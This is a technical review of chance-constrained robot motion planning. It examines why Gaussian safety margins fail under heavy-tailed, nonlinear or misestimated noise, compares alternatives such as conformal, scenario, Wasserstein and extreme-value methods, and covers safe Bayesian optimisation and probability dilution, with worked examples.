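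The damage depends strongly on the confidence level.

| Allowed violation rate | Gaussian margin | Actual rate under Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 cm | 3.3% |
| 1% | 4.7 cm | 1.4% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 8.2 cm | 1 in 350 |

At 95% confidence the robot is safer than required, so a test at that level would suggest that the Gaussian model is cautious. The 8.2 cm margin should limit the risk over a 500-step episode to 1%, but with independent Student-t errors the mallet would cross the edge in 76% of episodes, and keeping the risk at 1% would require a 44 cm margin. Canary's violation rates are also far above what a Gaussian tail predicts, which shows the same effect for the cost of a whole run.

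### Gaussian errors bent by motion

Errors can start out Gaussian and lose that shape as the robot moves. Suppose a robot drives 10 m with a Gaussian heading error whose standard deviation is 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. Its possible end points lie on an arc, so it falls short of the 10 m mark whichever way it veers. The shortfall has a mean of 5 cm and a standard deviation of 7.1 cm, so a Gaussian fit gives a 99% margin of 21 cm. The actual shortfall exceeds this margin in 3.8% of runs instead of the intended 1%. A planner that linearises the motion does worse, because it predicts no shortfall.

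Burnett and Boone (2026), in *Analytic Non-Gaussian Confidence Boundary Method for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Control*, simulated a stronger case, a spacecraft near a small asteroid. The initial position error was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m in each direction. After almost 24 hours of orbital motion, the cloud of possible positions had bent into a banana shape. The craft had to arrive inside a box, with a separate 99% chance constraint on each of its six sides. With a Gaussian ellipse, 92.2% of 5,000 simulated craft arrived inside the box, compared with 98.3% with a boundary corrected for the bend. Meeting all six constraints would leave at most 6% of craft outside, so the 7.8% left outside with the Gaussian ellipse means that at least one constraint failed.

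### A Gaussian and a conformal margin on a simulated car

*Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (D'Silva and Tsukamoto, 2026) compares a Gaussian margin with one taken directly from samples. A simulated car had to reach a goal in 200 steps without hitting a wall or a round obstacle, and the allowed failure rate was 10% at each step. The noise was either uniform or a mixture of three clusters, one near zero with 80% of the disturbances and one on each side with 10%.

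The Gaussian method estimated the mean and covariance of the noise from samples and propagated them through a linearised model of the car. The other method used conformal prediction, which sets the margin by ranking recorded errors. D'Silva and Tsukamoto ran each plan 200 times.

| | Gaussian margin | Conformal margin |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, mixture noise | 20.5% | 1.5% |
| Failure rate, uniform noise | 10% | 0% |
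| Average planning time | 103.8 s | 1.67 s |

With the Gaussian margin, the failure rate exceeded the 10% maximum under mixture noise and just met it under uniform noise. Each rate is the share of runs outside the limits at the worst single step, so the share that failed at some point may be higher.

The two methods also used different feedback controllers. The Gaussian plan used a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller computed from the linearised model, while the conformal plan used a neural network trained to pull the car back to its path. A controller that follows the path more closely reduces failures by itself, so the gap is not due to the noise model alone. A fair test of the margins would use the same controller for both.

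D'Silva and Tsukamoto attribute the Gaussian failures to heavier tails and to the car's nonlinear motion. Heavy tails cannot explain the result for uniform noise, which does not have them. The Gaussian margin was about 3.1 standard deviations of the predicted position error. If that prediction had been accurate, a sum of uniform disturbances would have crossed each limit less than 1% of the time. Most of the 10% must therefore have another cause, such as the linearised model or a poor estimate of the covariance.

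### Conformal prediction with 20 samples

The conformal margin for the car takes four steps.

1. Record K = 20 sequences of disturbances, and simulate the car following 20 random paths under them.
2. Give each simulation a score, which is an upper bound on how far the car strays from its path. The controller is meant to shrink any existing deviation to 21% at each step, so the bound adds up the disturbances with rapidly falling weights. It also adds a penalty wherever the learned controller shrinks the deviation too little.
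3. Sort the scores and take number ⌈(1 − α)(K + 1)⌉, where α is the allowed failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For α = 10% this is 0.9 × 21 = 18.9, so the 19th smallest score.
4. Plan a path that stays at least that far from the wall and the obstacle.

The rule works because a 21st score, from the real run, is equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks. Two of those ranks lie above the 19th recorded score, so the real run exceeds it with probability 2/21, or about 9.5%. This holds for noise of any shape, provided the scores are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

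A strict limit requires many samples. With 20 scores and α = 1%, the rule would require a 21st score, which does not exist. The rule needs at least 99 samples for a 1% limit and 49,999 for a limit of one in 50,000.

The 9.5% is also an average over all the sets of 20 samples the engineer could have recorded. For any one set, there is a 39% chance that the failure rate is above 10%, and a 7% chance that it is above 20%. Han and colleagues' estimate for underwater robots gives 95% confidence in the set that was recorded, but needs more samples.

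Exchangeability is doubtful here because the calibration paths are random, while an optimiser chooses the car's path. D'Silva and Tsukamoto prove a version of the guarantee that allows for this difference, but the size of the difference is unknown in advance. They used the plain rule in their experiments because the difference appeared small.

They also flew a small drone through obstacles 15 times, and it stayed within the predicted region every time. With a 10% failure rate per flight, this would happen about 21% of the time. Recording enough complete flights for calibration was impractical, so they fitted a Gaussian to the errors from trial flights and drew the 20 calibration sequences from it. The hardware test therefore assumed Gaussian errors, an assumption the method is meant to avoid.

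Some controllers recompute the conformal bound while the robot runs. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) does this for a robot arm, using a sliding window of recent data, and its guarantee holds only if the data in the window are exchangeable. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) aims for a bound that is correct at a required average rate over the long run. At a rate of 99%, the bound could fail 500 times in 50,000 steps, all in the same ten-second episode.

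### Sampled scenarios

A planner that can simulate the noise can test each plan against random futures. In scenario optimisation, the plan must satisfy the constraint in every sampled future. If the planner only has to choose how far inside the edge the mallet stops, it uses the largest sampled error as the margin. With 99 samples, a new error has a 1% chance of exceeding that margin. Plans with more adjustable quantities need more samples, because the optimiser can fit the plan to the particular futures sampled. *CC-VPSTO* (Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the theory mostly covers convex problems and requires many more samples than tests show to be necessary.

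Monte Carlo planners accept a plan if it fails in a small enough share of sampled futures. This is less conservative but tends to be too optimistic. Suppose the limit is 5% and the planner draws 100 futures. A plan with a true failure rate of 8% has an 18% chance of failing in five or fewer of them, and an optimiser that compares many such plans is likely to find one that passes by chance.

Brudermüller and colleagues correct for this by lowering the permitted share of failures among the samples. To be 95% confident that a given plan's true failure rate is at most 5%, a planner can accept at most one failure in 100 samples, or 38 in 1,000. This guarantee assumes that the plan does not depend on the samples, but the optimiser uses them to choose the plan. The method still performed reliably in simulation and on a real robot arm that reached across a conveyor belt while avoiding a randomly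 moving box.

Each sample is one possible course of the whole movement, so the planner can find the worst moment in each and estimate the overall risk directly. This avoids the unnecessary caution that Boole's inequality adds when errors persist from step to step. Sampling takes more computation, however, especially for rare failures, because few samples contain them.

### Wasserstein constraints

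A Wasserstein constraint must hold for every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of the recorded one, where the engineer chooses ε. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, moving 1% of the outcomes by 5 cm and leaving the rest in place is an average move of 0.05 cm.

Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, compute the worst case for a chance constraint without an optimiser. Their planner sorts the samples by their distance to the nearest obstacle and moves the closest ones into it until it has used all the movement that the radius ε allows. If every sample is 5 cm inside the table edge, a radius of 0.05 cm lets 1% of the probability reach the edge. For a CVaR constraint on a distance, the worst case adds at most ε/p to the CVaR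 of the samples. At 99% confidence (p = 0.01), a radius of 0.05 cm adds up to 5 cm to the margin.

The guarantee holds only if the radius is large enough to include the true distribution. One part of Gracia and colleagues' formula for a sufficient radius is

φ√(ln(1/β)/(2N)),

where φ is the full range of possible errors, N is the number of samples and β is a permitted chance that the set misses the true distribution. Suppose the errors lie between −10 and 10 cm and β is 5%. With 1,000 samples this part alone is 0.77 cm, so a 1% limit would keep the samples about 77 cm from the edge. Reducing it to 0.05 cm takes 240,000 samples. But if no error can exceed 10 cm, the mallet can satisfy the hard constraint by staying 10 cm inside the edge. In this simple case, the guarantee is useful only with an enormous amount of data.

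Gracia and colleagues reduce the number of samples by learning separate sets for a few components of the state at a time. They also assume linear dynamics and a known range for the noise. They write that, as far as they know, every earlier sampling-based planner with Wasserstein sets treated the radius as a tuning parameter. A tuned radius makes the planner more cautious but doesn't provide a stated confidence level.

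Hakobyan and Yang (2020), in *Learning-Based Distributionally Robust Motion Control with Gaussian Processes*, tested the effect of the radius on a simulated car that had to complete a lap around two vehicles that sometimes turned abruptly. A planner that used the CVaR of 50 samples collided, while planners with three different radii all finished. The largest radius made the lap 5% slower than the smallest and raised the planner's cost by 43%. Each plan took about 0.7 seconds to compute, but the simulated time step was 0.01 seconds, so the method was far from real-time use.

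Wang, Tang and colleagues (*U-OBCA*, 2026) centre the set of possible distributions on a Gaussian instead of on samples and turn the constraint into a formula that standard solvers can handle. They assume that the covariances are known, and so is a limit on how far the true distribution is from the Gaussian. They call the assumption about the limit mild because it always holds if the limit is large enough, but a larger limit also makes the planner more cautious.

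### Modelling the shape of the noise

An engineer can also keep the margin formula and give it more information about the noise. The Cornish–Fisher expansion, which Burnett and Boone use in their correction, replaces the Gaussian multiplier z with

z + γ(z² − 1)/6,

where γ is the skewness, the average cubed error divided by σ³. The exponential errors in the table at the start have a skewness of 2 when their long tail points towards the edge. The multiplier rises from 2.33 to 3.80 and the margin from 4.7 to 7.6 cm, which lowers the violation rate from 3.6% to 0.8%.

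This correction needs little computation but works only for mild departures from a Gaussian. The pedestrian's possible turns are symmetric, so their skewness is zero and the correction leaves the violation rate at 4.2%. For the Student-t errors, the skewness is undefined.

A Gaussian mixture is a better fit when there are distinct options, such as a pedestrian who may or may not turn. The planner multiplies each component's tail probability by the probability of that component, adds the results, and finds the margin at which the total is 1%. This is how the 68 cm margin for the pedestrian was calculated. A separate 99% constraint for each component, similar to DiffCVaR's approach, would require 83 cm because it doesn't account for how unlikely a turn is.

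The mixture has to come from a predictor that identifies the options. Xue and colleagues use a diffusion model, a neural network that generates possible paths by removing noise step by step. Their version outputs several paths with probabilities, and a small second network estimates a Gaussian spread around each. This avoids drawing hundreds of paths at every control step. In four pedestrian tests, the resulting distributions fitted the actual paths better on average than estimates from 256 sampled paths.

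For heavy tails, Ye and Tang use extreme value theory, which models only the largest errors. Their method fits a power law to the errors above a high threshold and extends it to errors larger than any in the data. Suppose 1% of errors exceed 5.2 cm, and the probability of exceeding a given size falls with the cube of that size. The size that only one error in 50,000 exceeds is passed 500 times less often, so it is about 5.2 × 500^(1/3) = 41 cm, close to the correct 44 cm.

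In simulations with Student-t noise, this margin reduced violations by a factor of about six for a chemical process and about ten for a wheeled robot, compared with a Gaussian margin. The theory assumes independent disturbances and linear dynamics, and the extrapolation assumes that the power law continues beyond the data. Ye and Tang also prove that linear feedback can make large deviations less frequent but cannot turn a heavy tail into a light one.

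### When a Gaussian margin is adequate

The usual argument for modelling noise as Gaussian is that, by the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent errors is approximately Gaussian whatever their individual distributions. Dai, Schaffert and colleagues (2018) justify their noise model this way in *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots*, because a robot's errors accumulate over time.

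Summing the exponential errors brings the violation rate closer to the intended 1%. A 99% Gaussian margin fails 3.6% of the time for a single error, 1.8% for a sum of 25 and 1.4% for a sum of 100. The sum approaches a Gaussian more slowly in the tail. With a margin meant to allow one violation in 50,000, a sum of 100 errors still crosses the limit nearly six times as often as intended.

Good feedback weakens the argument, because it removes old errors before many can add up. If the controller halves the existing error at every step, the last few disturbances make up most of the total, and the 99% margin fails 3.2% of the time, almost as often as it does for a single error.

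Heavy tails weaken it too. When a sum of heavy-tailed errors is very large, the cause is usually one huge error rather than many moderate ones, which Ye and Tang call the "one-big-jump principle". For a sum of 100 Student-t errors, this principle gives a violation rate of about one in 3,300 when the margin is designed for one in 50,000.

The Gaussian assumption is still reasonable for many ground robots. Burnett and Boone accept that it often holds because the robots' motion is close enough to linear or their measurements are frequent enough. Other approximations also make plans more conservative. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) cites tests in which the actual risk of a planned path was well below the limit set by its chance constraint. That margin can offset a violation rate two or three times too high.

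The Gaussian margin is also quick to apply, although planning with it can still be slow, taking 103.8 seconds for D'Silva and Tsukamoto's car. If the errors form a single cluster with no long tail towards the limit, a more complex method would gain little at 95% or 99% confidence. For a risk limit of one in 50,000, the engineer needs evidence about the tail, because two distributions that look alike in a few hundred recorded errors can require margins of 8 cm and 44 cm.

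## When the estimate of the noise is wrong

Every Gaussian margin is a multiple of σ, and σ is an estimate. Suppose the mallet's position error has a standard deviation of 2 cm, but the engineer believes it is 1 cm. The 99% margin is then 2.3 cm instead of 4.7 cm. A 2.3 cm margin is only 1.16 times the true standard deviation, so the mallet stays inside the edge 88% of the time rather than 99%.

The stricter the limit, the more the same mistake matters.

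| Allowed violation rate | Actual rate if σ is 10% too low | Actual rate if σ is half the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9% | 20.5% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 50 |

An estimate of σ from 50 independent Gaussian errors is typically off by about 10%. To be 95% sure of not understating σ, an engineer would need to multiply the estimate by 1.2, or by 1.64 with only ten errors. König, Ozols and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning*, take a similar precaution with a precision-motion system for semiconductor manufacturing. They repeat each experiment several times, estimate the variance of the results and use a cautious upper bound on it. They do this only for the performance score, and assume a fixed noise variance for the safety constraint. Repeating an experiment also doesn't reveal a constant offset.

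### Where σ comes from

Many robots take σ from a Kalman filter, which reports a variance along with each position estimate. Suppose a position drifts randomly with variance q per second and the sensor noise has strength r. The reported variance Σ then changes at the rate q − Σ²/r and settles at √(qr). The engineer supplies q and r, and no sensor reading appears in the equation, so more data does not correct Σ if those values are wrong. If both are a quarter of what they should be, the filter weights its readings as it would with the correct values and produces the same position estimates, but the σ it reports is half the true value.

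*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) builds a safety filter on such estimates. The filter enlarges each obstacle by three reported standard deviations, which guarantees at least a 98.9% probability of safety at any one moment in two dimensions. The proof assumes Gaussian errors and a correct reported covariance. If the reported standard deviation is half the true value, the guarantee falls to 67.5%. The 98.9% guarantee still holds if the engineer uses an upper bound on the true covariance instead.

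A single σ can also match the average noise but be too small where the noise is largest. Suppose a camera's error has a standard deviation of 1 cm at one end of the table and 3 cm at the other, where visibility is poor, and the mallet spends equal time at both. A σ of 2.2 cm matches the average squared error and gives a 99% margin of 5.2 cm. With that margin, the mallet crosses the edge 4.1% of the time at the poorly visible end.

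Paudel and Borquez simulated a car whose position error grew as it drove away from a radio beacon. They ran each filter 2,000 times.

| Margin | Runs with a collision | Steps in which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 19% |
| Fixed, for the typical error near the obstacle | 0.15% | 29% |
| Fixed, for the largest error anywhere | 0% | 49% |
| Follows the reported covariance and its predicted growth | 0% | 29% |

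A fixed margin therefore prevented almost all collisions here, but making it large enough for the worst error meant intervening much more often.

When the robot learns the constraint itself, σ often comes from a Gaussian process. This model needs a length scale, roughly the distance over which values stay similar. Suppose σ is 5 cm without any data, the sensor noise is 2 cm, and the only measurement is 10 cm away. A length scale of 10 cm gives a σ of 4.1 cm for the constraint, but a length scale of 30 cm gives 2.4 cm. The variance formula uses the locations of the measurements but not their results, so surprising results do not increase σ unless the software refits the length scale. Hakobyan and Yang predict the movement of another car with this kind of model, and show a case where the car turns abruptly and leaves the predicted path.

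Far from its data, a Gaussian process at least returns to its initial σ of 5 cm. A neural network such as D-ATACOM's safety critic has no such default. Training fits its σ only to the states in the data, so in an unfamiliar state the network may output a small σ even when its error is large.

### From a sensor reading to the true distance

A sensor test measures how readings scatter around a known position, but a margin must be based on the distribution of the true position given a reading. These distributions have the same spread only if all positions were equally likely before the reading. Random pushes on the mallet don't cause this problem, because they change the true position and the noise model describes them directly.

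Suppose that, before any reading, the true overshoot has a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. The sensor then gives a reading c with an error of standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the true overshoot given the reading is again Gaussian, with

mean = (τ²c + σ²m)/(τ² + σ²) and variance = τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²).

If τ and σ are both 2 cm, the mean lies halfway between the reading and m, and the standard deviation is 1.4 cm.

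| Average position before the reading | Reading | Result with the 4.7 cm margin | Actual chance of an overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the edge | 5 cm inside | Passes | 3.9% |
| 8 cm inside | 4 cm inside | Fails | 1 in 90,000 |

In the first case, the margin allows a mallet with almost four times the permitted 1% risk. In the second, it rules out one that is extremely safe. A Kalman filter makes this calculation at every step, using its own prediction in place of m, so a poor prediction distorts the result.

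### When an optimiser chooses among noisy readings

Suppose a planner compares ten paths, each of which would take the mallet just past the edge. It checks each path with a separate noisy reading and a 95% margin. An unsafe path passes if its reading is wrong by at least 3.3 cm in the favourable direction, which has a 5% chance. The probability that one or more of the ten pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

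With 100 such paths, the probability is 99.4%. The optimiser then chooses from the paths that passed. The Monte Carlo planners described earlier have the same problem when they compare many plans on the same sampled futures.

The planner can divide the 5% among the ten paths, which raises the margin from 3.3 to 5.2 cm. It can also take a fresh reading of the chosen path, which lowers the chance of accepting an unsafe one from 40% to 2%. If all ten paths share a single position error, they pass or fail together, and that chance stays at 5%.

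A Bayesian check with the correct starting distribution needs no such correction. For separate paths with independent errors, the 3.9% risk that the table above gives for a reading of 5 cm inside stays the same however many other paths the planner has rejected. But the starting distribution has to describe the paths that the optimiser proposes, and an optimiser that gains from going near the edge will propose riskier paths than a person would.

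Selecting the best of several noisy scores also overstates performance. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, warn that the best score may not belong to the best controller. They recommend choosing the tested setting for which the model predicts the best average performance.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes a controller by running experiments on the robot while trying to keep each one safe. Its best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) adapts to robots. Let θ be the controller's settings and c(θ) the largest overshoot in a run.

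1. Start with at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all noisy readings so far. It gives a mean μ(θ) and a standard deviation σ(θ) for every setting.
3. Treat a setting as safe only if μ(θ) + βσ(θ) ≤ 0.
4. Among the safe settings, consider those that might be the best or might reveal further safe ones. Test the most uncertain of them.
5. Add the new readings and repeat.

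A setting with a mean of −6 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm counts as safe with β = 2 but not with β = 4.

The algorithm chooses its own experiments, so a bound that holds for one setting at a time would fail through selection. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, explain that the bound must hold for all settings and all steps t together:

P(|c(θ) − μ_t(θ)| ≤ β_tσ_t(θ) for every θ and t) ≥ 1 − δ.

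Whichever setting the algorithm picks, the bound already covers it. One valid choice, for a model noise variance λ below 1, is

β_t = B + (R/√λ)√(ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Here R bounds the scale of the real noise, and the matrix K_t describes how similar the tested settings are. B is an upper limit on the constraint function's norm, which measures how large and irregular the function is relative to the model. If R = √λ and δ is 1%, the square root is at least 3.03, so β is always above 3.

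Stenger and colleagues report that most practical applications set β to 2 or 3, which often invalidates the guarantee but may still make the robot cautious. They also cite a study that traced safety violations to wrong Gaussian process settings. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no SafeOpt implementation that had used a theoretically valid β.

Calculating β properly is not enough, because engineers rarely know B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) cites experiments in which too small a B led to significant violations, and concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while they depend on B. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates B from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm.

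Fiedler and colleagues replace B with limits on the noise and on how fast the constraint can change. If a reading is −6 cm and the error is at most 4 cm, the true overshoot is at most −2 cm. If the overshoot changes by at most 10 cm per unit of a setting, every value within 0.2 units of the tested one is safe. These limits are easier to interpret than B, but Gaussian noise has no maximum error.

Understating the noise can be just as harmful. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) ran a standard algorithm with an assumed noise scale of 0.00001, and it tested unsafe settings. The real noise grew with the setting, and at a setting of 0.1 its standard deviation was more than 2,000 times the assumed scale. Tokmak and colleagues attribute the unsafe tests to heavy tails and varying noise, but such a large understatement could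 have caused them under Gaussian noise too.

Their own method samples the noise distribution and uses the largest error as a bound. For a single function with their settings, it draws 71 samples for the first experiment and 171 for the 200th. None of 200 experiments on a simulated robot arm was unsafe. The engineer still has to supply the noise distribution, so a wrong σ produces a wrong bound.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) builds on another version, which adjusts β during the run, and tests its method on a chemical reaction simulator and a set of film ratings. The algorithm raises β after a violation and lowers it gradually otherwise, to keep the violation rate over the whole run below a chosen limit. This corrects a β that is too small, but only after violations have occurred.

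### Predicted and actual risk in a simulated crowd

A planner is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what happens. Of the steps where it predicts a 2% risk of collision, about 2% should end in one. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) tested calibration in simulation. A wheeled robot drove 36 metres along a featureless corridor among walking people. Twenty times a second, the planner compared 400 possible movements over the next two seconds and estimated the collision risk of each, using the uncertainty in both the robot's own position and the people's future positions.

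Serfling and colleagues then deliberately set each uncertainty too small or too large and ran every combination at least 100 times. These are the results for the densest crowd.

| Prediction uncertainty | Localisation uncertainty | Reached the goal | Average speed | Predicted risk per step | Steps too close to a person | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 88% | 0.80 m/s | 0.09% | 4.8% | 1.04 |
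| Too small | Too large | 47% | 0.80 m/s | 0.04% | 5.3% | 1.16 |
| Too large | Too small | 95% | 0.72 m/s | 1.59% | 4.1% | 0.13 |
| Too large | Too large | 67% | 0.80 m/s | 0.76% | 4.8% | 0.20 |

The log loss is a scoring rule for probabilities, averaged over all steps, and lower is better. Before averaging, a collision adds 3.0 to the total if the planner had predicted a 5% risk and 6.9 if it had predicted 0.1%. Serfling and colleagues also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

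A forecast that gave the average collision rate at every step would have a log loss between 0.17 and 0.21 in these four cases. The planner did clearly better than this forecast only when prediction uncertainty was inflated and localisation uncertainty was understated. It did far worse when prediction uncertainty was understated.

Predicted risk was too low in all four cases, by a factor of 2.6 at best and more than 100 at worst. Part of the gap probably arises because the planner and the evaluation define a collision differently. The planner's formula counts a collision if a person is inside a square that extends 0.4 m from the robot's centre to each side, but the evaluation counts any distance below 0.8 m, which covers an area about three times as large. If the code follows the printed formula, even perfect uncertainty estimates would give too low a risk, so the scores don't measure the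 uncertainty estimates alone.

Serfling and colleagues describe the third case as the freezing robot problem, in which a planner's uncertainty is so large that it finds hardly any acceptable path. This robot was slower, taking 57 seconds instead of about 47, but it did not freeze, and it reached the goal most often.

### Probability dilution

The fourth case is more surprising because inflating both uncertainties, instead of the prediction uncertainty alone, cut the success rate from 95% to 67%, while the predicted risk halved and the robot sped up. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution, in which a planner spreads a person's possible positions over such a large area that little probability remains at any one spot, including the robot's path.

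Suppose a collision means coming within 0.8 m of a person, and the position error is Gaussian with the same standard deviation in both directions.

| Standard deviation | Risk when heading straight for the estimated position | Risk when passing 2 m to the side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 97% | below 0.01% |
| 1 m | 27% | 5.0% |
| 4 m | 2.0% | 1.7% |

At 4 m, the planner would gain almost nothing from a detour, and under a 5% limit it would accept a path straight at the person.

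The problem first came up with satellites. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) calls it paradoxical that noisier tracking data lead to a lower computed collision probability. If two satellites collide when they pass within 10 m and the position error is 200 m in each direction, the computed probability can never exceed about 0.13%, even if they are on a collision course. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) concludes that operators with such data will always compute a high confidence that the satellites are safe, whether or not they are.

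If σ is correct, a low collision probability is correct as an average over many encounters, since few satellites with such readings would collide. But an operator who acts only on the computed probability would never move the few that were about to be hit. A robot can often do better by slowing down and taking another reading.

Dilution does not affect the margin at the table edge. Everything beyond the edge is unsafe, so as σ grows, the chance of an overshoot for a mallet inside the edge rises towards 50%. Dilution can occur around a person because a person occupies a small area, and a wide distribution puts most of its probability elsewhere. Nayak and Eskandarian's planner avoids dilution by replacing each pedestrian with a straight line, because the margin from a line always grows with σ.

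Dilution is therefore a real effect, but the crowd experiment is weak evidence that it caused the failures. Serfling and colleagues argue that the diluted risk fell below the planner's rejection threshold, which they set to 0.95. One of their formulas limits the collision probability to one minus the threshold, or 5%, but their rejection rule discards a movement only if its risk exceeds the threshold itself, or 95%. If the code follows the rejection rule, the planner would almost never reject a movement, with or without dilution. Dilution could still lead the robot to choose riskier movements, because the planner also adds a penalty in proportion to the predicted risk.

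The localisation setting is a more serious problem. Serfling and colleagues changed the motion noise assumed by the localisation software, which affects both the position estimate and the reported uncertainty. Their consistency check compares the size of the errors with the reported variance, so it does not show whether the errors grew. In the densest crowd, the success rate varies closely with this setting.

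| Assumed motion noise | Success rates |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95% and 88% |
| 0.2 (standard) | 78% |
| 0.4 | 67% and 47% |

The largest drop, from 88% to 47%, occurred when prediction uncertainty was understated. The predicted risk there was already below 0.1%, so dilution could hardly have lowered it further. Poorer localisation would explain both drops. Success also required reaching a goal area, so a robot that lost track of its position in the featureless corridor could fail without hitting anyone. An experiment to isolate dilution would have to leave the localisation software unchanged, enlarge only the covariance it passes to the planner, and count collisions separately from missed goals.
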